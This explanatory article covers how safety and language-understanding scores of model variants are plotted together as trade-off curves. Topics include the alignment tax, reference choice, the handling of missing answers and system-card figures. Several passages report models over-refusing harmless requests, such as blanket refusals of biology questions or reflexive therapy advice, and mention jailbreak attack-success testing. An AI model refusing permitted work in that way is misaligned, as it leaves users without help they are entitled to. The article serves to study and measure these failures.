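# Reporting safety and language understanding scores together as trade-off curves

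## What a safety and understanding curve shows, and where the practice began

A safety and understanding curve plots several versions of one language model by how safely each version handles risky prompts and how well it reads, reasons and answers questions. Developers draw these curves because methods that make a model safer, such as further training on human judgements or a standing instruction in the prompt, can also change its other abilities, sometimes for the worse. The plot shows how much safety or understanding they gave up to get more of the other.

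Each point is one version of the model, called a variant. A variant might be a checkpoint saved partway through training, a merge of two models' weights, or a model run at a particular decoding setting, such as temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Variants that differ only in the value of one setting form a sweep, and the curve is the line that connects them in order of that value.

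The safety score is the share of test prompts that a variant handles safely. The understanding score is its accuracy on tests of language understanding, knowledge or reasoning. Higher scores are better on both measures.

Safety and language understanding scores are each misleading without the other. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. It would still score 100 percent on a test made up of harmful requests. Real systems can show a milder version of this problem. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful outcomes than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those outcomes were refusals. Accuracy scores, in turn, can miss harmful answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions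 with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) included a hand-picked exchange in which a user asks their model how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model responds with a fluent paragraph of tips, a problem that no reading-comprehension test would have detected.

Safety and understanding scores together can still miss over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. The standard example in *aiXamine* (2025), a safety testing platform, is "how to kill a Python process". Exam-style benchmarks contain few questions that sound alarming, so a variant could refuse this request without lowering its understanding score. Some evaluators therefore measure over-refusal separately.

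### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose an evaluator measures three variants and writes each one's scores as (safety, understanding), in percent. A is (70, 68), B is (85, 66) and C is (84, 61).

One variant dominates another when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. B dominates C because it is 1 point safer and 5 points more accurate, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since B is 15 points safer but 2 points less accurate. The choice between them depends on what the developer wants the model for.

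The Pareto front is the set of variants that no other variant dominates, which here are A and B. C is 14 points safer than A, so A does not dominate it, and C is off the front only because the evaluator also measured B. A front therefore depends on which variants an evaluator tried, and a new variant can push an old one off it. It also doesn't account for measurement error in the scores. B is only one point safer than C, and if a second run of the test put C ahead, C would be back on the front.

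### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the understanding score of a named reference model minus the understanding score of the aligned variant. With A as the reference, B has a tax of 2 points and C has a tax of 7. If the aligned variant scores higher than the reference, the difference is negative and is called an alignment bonus. When the training is specifically for safety, researchers also call the tax a safety tax. The figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the reference, which is usually the model before alignment.

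According to Wiktionary, the phrase *alignment tax* first appeared in an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for any competence one gives up by insisting on an aligned system. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* later divided it into three kinds. A performance tax is any drop in performance on some capability from the unaligned model to the aligned one, a development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, and the third kind is the delay before release. A safety and understanding curve shows only the performance tax.

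Leike defined that tax one capability at a time, so a single model can lose performance on translation and gain it on something else. He also suggested measuring the tax by the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain its old performance, a unit closer to money than benchmark points are. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Plots still usually use points, but regaining two points may take little computation on one benchmark and a great deal on another.

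### The first measurements

The earliest of the studies behind the practice, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a prompt, which is about the lightest intervention there is. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers tested models built at the AI company Anthropic with and without it. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size).

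On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size. This drop is hard to interpret because Askell and colleagues found that changing the format of the Lambada questions affected accuracy far more than the prompt did.

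On the safety side, the prompt made the models' text less toxic, and when the opening text was toxic, the reduction grew with model size. The coding improvement came from versions that the team had trained further on code. Because the two improvements do not belong to quite the same variants, they do not establish that a large model with the prompt is better on both measures than one without it. Askell and colleagues also cautioned that heavier interventions might still have drawbacks.

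The heavier intervention came a few months later, from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and trained it on human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, which predicts how much a contractor would like an answer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. The result was InstructGPT. Its training maximised the average of a sum with three parts:

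reward − β · log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + γ · log p_new(ordinary text)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and p_start is the probability assigned by the model it started from. The β term penalizes drifting from the starting model. The γ term mixes some of the original pretraining back in by rewarding the model for predicting the kind of text it saw then. The first two parts are averaged over user prompts, and the third over pretraining text.

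With γ at zero, performance fell on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues singled out four: SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that need arithmetic or counting over a passage), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a description) and translation from French to English. The scores below are for the largest model, prompted with a few worked examples before each question. The fifth row, RTE, tests whether one statement follows from another. HellaSwag and RTE scores are accuracies, SQuAD and DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

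| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Human feedback, γ = 0 | Human feedback with pretraining mixed in | Tax at γ = 0 | Tax with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 | −9.7 | −15.1 |

The loss was large and very uneven across benchmarks. The same training lowered the SQuAD score by nearly 18 points and raised the RTE score, although RTE has only 277 questions, so its scores are imprecise. Mixing pretraining back in removed most of the loss. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD recovered only to 59.85, compared with 64.30 for GPT-3, and DROP stayed at 15.23, compared with 27.53.

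Ouyang and colleagues then varied each of the two weights on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using SQuAD and DROP as the tests. The losses on both disappeared once γ reached 20 or more. The predicted reward on held-out prompts fell somewhat as γ rose, but a value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes, and the contractors' ratings changed little with the exact value. Raising the penalty β worked much less well. Even at 2.0, a hundred times its default, the benchmark losses remained and the predicted reward had dropped sharply. A variant with a well-chosen γ therefore dominates the heavily penalised ones, in the sense defined above. The team concluded that the pretraining data itself protected the model's abilities, and that holding the model near its starting point was no substitute.

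Safety and understanding curves developed directly from these sweeps, but the second quantity in the sweeps was predicted reward, not a safety score. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Toxicity barely changed unless the prompt asked for respectful language. For the largest model, the average toxicity score rose from 0.231 to 0.234 without that instruction and fell from 0.233 to 0.196 with it. So the losses in the table come mostly from learning to follow instructions.

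*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added harmlessness to the training. The Anthropic team collected separate sets of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, trained models on both, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks at each model size. Small models scored much lower after this training, a loss the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when they saw no worked examples, and about the same when they did. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was the only benchmark on which the large models did worse. The team warned that alignment research on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

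This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI result. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters is much larger than any of the Anthropic models, yet its scores fell substantially without mixing. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's largest losses were on reading comprehension and translation, neither of which Bai and colleagues included. But both teams used HellaSwag, where the OpenAI model's score fell and the large Anthropic models' scores rose. The training methods also differed, including in the size of the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters at OpenAI and up to 52 billion at Anthropic. No experiment in either paper isolates which difference mattered.

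Bai and colleagues cautioned that they had gathered the human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size. Their multiple-choice format also tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, so the switch from tax to bonus may look more abrupt than it is. The bonus also shrinks against a stronger baseline. On HumanEval, the trained 52-billion-parameter code model beat its untrained counterpart, but the untrained model did slightly better than the trained one when given a prompt with a couple of code examples.

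The same team ran into the refusal problem earlier in the project, when many of its models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and was much easier to learn than being helpful. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

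They also measured the tension directly in their preference models (their name for reward models). Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and 1.5 percent in the largest. This was already a sweep of a single setting, but it compared safety with helpfulness rather than language understanding, and it covered only the models that judge the assistants' answers.

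By December 2022 the plot was close to its present form. *Constitutional AI* charts harmlessness against helpfulness for assistants with 52 billion parameters. Each line follows one training run, and the points along it are successive checkpoints. Both axes are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The assistants trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between the two scores. Those trained on an AI's judgements of harm were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, which would now be called a better front. Crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so refusing everything was unlikely to earn a high score. The team left error bars off the chart for clarity.

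The remaining step was to replace helpfulness on the curve with accuracy on language tests. Researchers have since measured the safety tax many more times, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a separate heading for it.

To make such a curve today, an evaluator chooses the variants and the two measures, averages the results over questions and benchmarks, and estimates the uncertainty of each average. The evaluator then tests whether the differences between variants are larger than chance would produce, and can then draw the Pareto front and pick a setting from it.

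## Choosing the variants and the two measures

A trade-off curve should show how much language understanding is lost when a setting is changed to make a model safer. This requires a sweep, in which the variants differ only in that setting. If understanding falls as safety rises, the setting is then the likely cause. Evaluators also plot unrelated models on the same two axes, which produces a scatter. These models differ in size, training data, developer and release date as well as in safety training, so the plot cannot show which of these differences affected the scores.

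*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, includes a scatter plot of this kind. It plots safety against LMArena Elo, a rating of general ability based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the correlation is only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models rated above it. The plot is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show what either model would lose if its developer made it safer.

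A scatter can even slope the opposite way from every sweep inside it. Suppose three developers put a small, a medium and a large model through the same safety training, with these invented scores, written as (safety, understanding):

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small | (60, 50) | (70, 48) |
| Medium | (70, 60) | (80, 58) |
| Large | (80, 70) | (90, 68) |

Each model loses 2 points of understanding and gains 10 points of safety. But across all six data points, the correlation between the two scores is +0.78, because the larger models are better at both. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A scatter plot with no trend, like the one in *PropensityBench*, is just as compatible with understanding falling, rising or staying the same as each model becomes safer.

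Scatter plots are also unstable when they contain few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if a recorded agent session was unsafe. Among the first seven models, those that did least harm on AgentHarm tended to mistake harmless sessions for unsafe ones. The rank correlation was −0.64, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order and −1 means the reverse order. This apparent trade-off between safety and excessive caution disappeared with 18 models, when the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Comparing only models from the same developer didn't help much. For the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation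 between knowledge and safety varied in sign, and averaged −0.14 on one safety test and +0.26 on another.

Comparisons of training methods fall in between. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four preference-training methods (PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO) and found that DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, while PPO and DPO did best on safety. If all the methods start from the same model, an evaluator can reasonably ask whether one variant dominates another. But a line through their points would be meaningless because the methods have no natural order.

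### What has to stay the same

A sweep isolates the setting only if the evaluator tests every variant in the same way. Unless one of them is itself the setting under study, these should stay fixed:

- The test questions. If the evaluator samples 500 questions from a larger benchmark, every variant should get the same 500. Wang, Han and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and ran it themselves instead of relying on developers' published scores.
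- The prompts, including any worked examples before the question.
- The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the chat template, which marks where the user's words end and the model's begin. A model that learned to refuse in one format may not refuse in another.
- The token limit, which caps the length of a response. A variant that reasons at greater length can run out of room before it answers, and an automatic scorer will usually mark that as wrong.
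- The judge and its version, since a stricter judge lowers the safety score of a variant that has not changed.

Changing the prompt halfway through a sweep could easily hide a tax of two points. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation. On four benchmarks where a freely written answer had to match a label exactly, the average rank correlation with HELM was 0.25. On the other ten shared benchmarks, it was 0.74. The team thought this was probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model the expected format, and theirs did not. The comparison is rough because only three models appeared in both evaluations.

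### The reference model

The size of the tax depends on which model the evaluator uses as the baseline. Suppose a model scores 40 on a maths test after pretraining, 55 after instruction tuning (training to follow requests), 75 after further training to reason step by step, and 70 after safety training. The evaluator would find a tax of 5 points relative to the reasoning model, but a bonus of 15 points relative to the instruction-tuned model and 30 relative to the pretrained model. All three figures are correct, but only the 5-point tax measures the effect of safety training.

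*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. Its method removes the part of each safety update that would, to a first approximation, change the model's loss on a small set of general data. However, the experiments start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which were already instruction-tuned, and the gains are reported relative to those models. The published figures therefore don't measure the tax as defined. They probably differ from it most for skills that a model mostly learns after pretraining, such as following instructions.

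Their results also show how much the reference matters within safety training. The table tracks the Llama model through the two stages of ordinary safety training, without the new method. The first stage is supervised training on example answers, and the second is preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column uses the supervised model as the starting point for the second stage.

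| Benchmark | Instruct model | After supervised stage | After both stages | Tax relative to instruct model | Tax relative to supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.28 | 57.12 | 43.25 | 24.03 | 13.87 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 41.92 | 34.51 | 11.79 | 7.41 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 70.00 | 69.00 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 24.58 | 26.94 | −4.04 | −2.36 |

The final model is the same in both tax columns, but its tax on IFEval is 24 points in one and 14 in the other. The 24 points are the drop from the whole safety procedure, and the 14 points are the drop from adding preference training to a model that had already been through the first stage.

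Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a closer reference. They train reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and compare each one with the same reasoning model just before safety training. Their formula also cuts the tax off at zero:

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after)

Averaged over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, the score rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for the one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for the one with 14 billion. With the cut-off at zero, the taxes are 0, 0.68 and 0, an average of 0.23. Without it, they are −1.45, 0.68 and −0.49, an average bonus of 0.42. It is better to keep the sign, because the cut-off records every gain as zero and so turns measurement noise into tax. With the cut-off, a method that had no effect, but whose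 measured change was equally likely to be plus or minus one point, would show an average tax of half a point.

Even this reference does not isolate any loss caused by safety training, because *SAVeR²* trains on maths, coding and other reasoning problems at the same time as on safety data. The reasoning problems may have raised the scores and hidden a loss. In deriving their method, Sun, Liu and colleagues define a tax that avoids this problem by comparing the model after a single training step with what it would have been if that step had used only the reasoning data. But their main results compare the finished models only with the originals. A variant trained on the same reasoning problems without any safety data would be a better reference. For most sweeps, the natural reference is likewise the variant that went through the whole process with the safety part switched off.

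### The safety score

Evaluators usually base the safety score on one of three rates. The harmful-response rate is the share of risky prompts that get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that succeed. The refusal rate is the share of risky prompts that the model declines. Evaluators need to invert the first two so that a higher score is better.

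A low harmful-response rate can come from incompetence. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang, Han and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest accuracy on GPQA. Its safety score could reflect refusals or failed attempts. This is a serious problem for a trade-off curve, because a setting that simply damages the model would lower its understanding score and raise this kind of safety score, just as a real trade-off would. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would make it possible to tell the two apart.

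Attack success rates depend on the attack. When Wang, Han and colleagues used a single well-known role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts, no model had a perfect score. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the Qwen model scored 90.48 on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, after supervised safety training, but an automated attack that searches for text that makes the model comply still succeeded 32 percent of the time. Evaluators also have to decide whether to reuse the same attack prompts on every variant or run a new search for each. Reusing prompts tuned against the reference model takes less compute but may make the other variants look safer than they are.

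An evaluator who counts only refusals would mark a careful, safe answer to a borderline question as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes training the model for "safe-completions" instead of hard refusals, and reports better safety and much higher helpfulness than with the refusal-trained model o3. A refusal can also follow harmful reasoning. On a benchmark that scores final answers and reasoning separately, Sun, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 94.63 for its answers and 37.98 for its reasoning.

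One simple check is to calculate the score of a model that gives every session the same verdict. R-Judge uses F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right and recall R is the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the sessions are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some degree.

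### Over-refusal

On a test made up of harmful prompts, the undiscriminating model is the one that refuses everything, so over-refusal needs its own measurement on harmless prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested their method with and without harmless prompts in the training data:

| Variant | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.68 | 4.67 |
| Safety training without harmless prompts | 98.99 | 47.67 |
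| Safety training with harmless prompts | 96.05 | 22.33 |

The second variant scores almost 3 points higher on safety than the third, but it also refuses 47.67 percent of harmless prompts, more than twice as many as the third. Its safety results exactly match those of the 7-billion-parameter model in the paper's main tables, so it appears to be the model reported there with a tax of just 0.68 points. None of the maths, coding or knowledge tests detected this over-refusal.

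Desai and colleagues found the same tension across models. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. The team also tested whether one underlying trait could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Refusal and over-refusal needed separate traits more than any other pair of concepts they tried.

If an evaluator averages over-refusal into the safety score, a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other. The simplest solution is to report over-refusal in its own column, next to the two plotted scores. It could also be a third axis, and then a variant has to be at least as good on all three scores to dominate another. Either way, the scores need clear labels, because XSTest contains both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts. *SAVeR²* uses it to measure both over-refusal and safety, while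 *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* lists it under safety, so a reader comparing the two papers has to check which prompts each column covers.

### The understanding score

Knowledge tests such as MMLU are popular because they are inexpensive and easy to mark, but they can miss most of the language understanding a model loses in safety training. In the table above for the Llama model, safety training lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and the AdvGLUE score by almost 12. In OpenAI's early work with human feedback, scores also fell most on reading comprehension and translation. An understanding score should include at least one reading test and one reasoning test alongside the knowledge test, and the report should give each result separately as well as any average.

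Safety training can damage one ability and leave another intact, so the choice of benchmark matters. Scatter plots can hide this. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked models so similarly that the two concepts were hard to tell apart, but those rankings mostly compare models that are better or worse at everything.

A benchmark is no use in a sweep if every variant scores near the top. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Scores near chance are also a problem. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25 percent. The Llama model scored 22.90 before safety training, so its score had almost no room to fall, and its later rise to 26.94 is weak evidence that the training helped.

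Scores well below the guessing rate usually indicate missing answers. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran both stages of safety training on the Llama model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, its GPQA score fell to 10.27. Random guessing would score about 25, so lost knowledge alone wouldn't explain the result. The model more likely refused many of the questions or answered in a form the scorer couldn't read. The same variant scored 99.93 on StrongREJECT and only 16.82 on IFEval, which is consistent with either explanation.

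How missing answers are scored can change the sign of the tax. Suppose the reference model answers all 1,000 questions and scores 68 percent, while a variant gets 620 right and 280 wrong and gives no usable answer to the other 100.

| Treatment of missing answers | Variant's score | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| Leave out | 68.9 | −0.9 |
| Count as right | 72.0 | −4.0 |

If unusable outputs are left out, each variant is scored on a different set of questions, and the ones it answered may be easier. Wang, Han and colleagues had this problem on a test of resistance to planted instructions, where the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7 to 100 percent. They reported the score on usable outputs, then recalculated it twice, counting every unusable output first as a success and then as a failure. On R-Judge, they excluded a model that gave unreadable output 21 percent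 of the time.

A sensible main score for a trade-off curve counts missing answers as wrong, since the user got no answer. The evaluator should also report separate counts of refusals, unreadable answers and answers cut off by the token limit. If most of the missing answers are unreadable, a better answer parser may remove the apparent drop in language understanding. If most are refusals of ordinary exam questions, the loss to users is real, but the cause is over-refusal and the model may understand as much as before.

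Some products complicate this further by passing risky questions to another model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said the safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that independent testers treated these cases differently. Artificial Analysis included the replacement answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores with the replacement answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, a pattern that a science exam would reveal but an average over everyday use would hide. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether the variant is the model alone or the whole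 system that people use, and apply the same definition to both scores.

### What correlations across models can tell

A safety benchmark can also turn out to be a second test of understanding. To detect this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability benchmarks, put each benchmark on the same scale, and found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation. They used each model's position along this component as its capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark.

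The team treated correlations with capability below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which was used as an alignment test and grades conversations by how much people would like them, had a correlation of 78.7%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, reached 81.2%, and the ETHICS benchmark reached 82.2%. The three jailbreak tests were between −28% and −43%, and resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's opinion back, was −66.8%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The team used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

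The 40% cutoff is a convention, and an imprecise one. With 26 models, a correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 68% by the usual approximation. This assumes the models are independent, but models from the same family are not, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

Newer work by Desai and colleagues supports the main finding. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The results did support treating over-refusal as a separate concept. Patterns were similar for models from before and after October 2024. The team also found that benchmarks resembled each other partly because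 of how they were scored, and that using the same AI judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did.

These correlations help an evaluator choose a safety measure. If the safety axis were TruthfulQA, a setting that made the model generally worse would probably lower both scores, and safety and understanding would seem to rise and fall together on the curve. But the correlations don't show the trade-off within a model, because they come from differences in size and training that a sweep holds fixed. This distinction matters for the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, so they considered it highly misleading for comparing models, but they accepted that it may work well for comparing calibration techniques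 on a single model.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared different models and made a stronger claim, that the alignment tax disappears once scores take account of width, the number of values a model uses to represent each piece of text. Across the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on HellaSwag, which Amin used to measure reasoning, had a correlation of −0.989 with scores on TruthfulQA, meaning that better reasoning went with worse truthfulness. When Amin divided both scores by the model's width relative to the smallest Pythia model, the correlation became +0.963. The same division made the correlation positive in all four other families tested.

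Division by a shared quantity can produce this result by itself. Take four invented models whose reasoning rises exactly as their truthfulness falls:

| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 50 | 32 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 60 | 28 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The division changes the correlation from −1.00 to +0.98, although the models' performance stays the same. Width grows eightfold while the reasoning score only doubles, so the last two columns mostly reflect model width.

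Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a spurious positive correlation, and points to a separate measurement for support. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the similarity between representations of reasoning and truthfulness fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. This is some evidence that a narrow output layer squeezes the two into a smaller space, but it does not show that the trade-off between benchmark scores disappears when width is held constant. Training models with the same number of parameters but different widths would test that directly. Amin also says that finding a new model family in which the division fails to reduce the negative correlation would weaken the theory, but the arithmetic makes this unlikely whether or not the theory is true.

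A simpler objection is that the Pythia models were base models, with no instruction tuning or safety training, so there was no aligned variant to compare with a reference. The original correlation of −0.989 describes what happened as the models got bigger, and removing it by division would not remove an alignment tax.

### What system cards report

Developers publish much of their safety data in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The cards cover both harmful and harmless requests, but they compare different releases, so the results form a scatter of points rather than a curve. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. The two models differ in far more than a safety setting, so this change may not be movement along a single trade-off curve, though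 it looks like it. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on its usual policy, wellbeing and bias tests, but the safeguards around a model can behave differently from the model itself. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic said that its classifiers, separate systems that screen requests, would still block some harmless uses as a precaution, though with fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch.

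The tests also change over time. By GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models were scoring near the maximum on its standard test of disallowed content. The GPT-5.6 card instead reports results on harder conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A lower score in a newer card may therefore mean only that the test got harder. The main measure is the share of responses that do not break the relevant policy, so a needless refusal would count as a pass.

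Headline figures often lack the detail needed to draw a trade-off curve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave only the percentages. The 32.5-point gap is unlikely to be chance on a test of any reasonable size. But to plot the two models' safety against their understanding, a reader would also need an interval for each figure, and over-refusal and understanding scores for the same versions with the same safeguards switched on.

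## Averaging over questions, repeated answers and benchmarks

Testing a variant produces thousands of scores, but a trade-off curve plots only two numbers per variant. Evaluators usually average repeated answers to the same question, then the questions in each benchmark, and then the benchmarks on each axis. Their choices about how to average can change the measured alignment tax by several points for the same model.

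### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a variant can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. This matters most on short tests. AIME, an American school mathematics competition also used as a reasoning benchmark, has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each. Scores on the 2024 questions (AIME24) varied by up to 15 points when only the random seed changed. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows single runs of one DeepSeek model scoring from 30 to 70 percent on the 2025 questions.

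Safety scores vary between runs too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five runs of a safety benchmark on the same model. The scores differed enough that a lucky or unlucky run might have changed a researcher's interpretation.

The usual remedy is to collect several answers to each question. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. If a variant answers question i K times, and each answer x scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, then

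score on question i = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) / K

The evaluator then averages these scores over the questions. Averaging all the answers at once gives the same result if every question has the same number of answers. If some questions have fewer, perhaps because requests timed out, averaging within each question first still gives every question equal weight.

The order also matters for the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a standard error calculated from all the answers together is wrong, because answers to the same question are not independent. Ten runs of AIME produce 300 answers but cover only 30 questions.

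### The chance of at least one harmful answer

On a safety benchmark, the average over repeated answers estimates how often a single request gets a harmful response. Someone determined to get one can simply ask again. If a prompt has probability p of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2 percent, ten tries give an 18 percent chance.

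This formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using a benchmark's average rate in it usually gives too high a figure, because some prompts are much riskier than others. The invented benchmarks below all have an average harmful rate of 2 percent. The last two columns show the share of prompts expected to produce at least one harmful answer.

| How the risk is spread | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
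| Every prompt has a 2% risk | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| A tenth of prompts have a 20% risk, the rest none | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in 50 always fails, the rest never | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the prompts that fail do so on the first try, so asking again adds nothing. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator therefore has to apply the formula to each prompt and average the results, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) do in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

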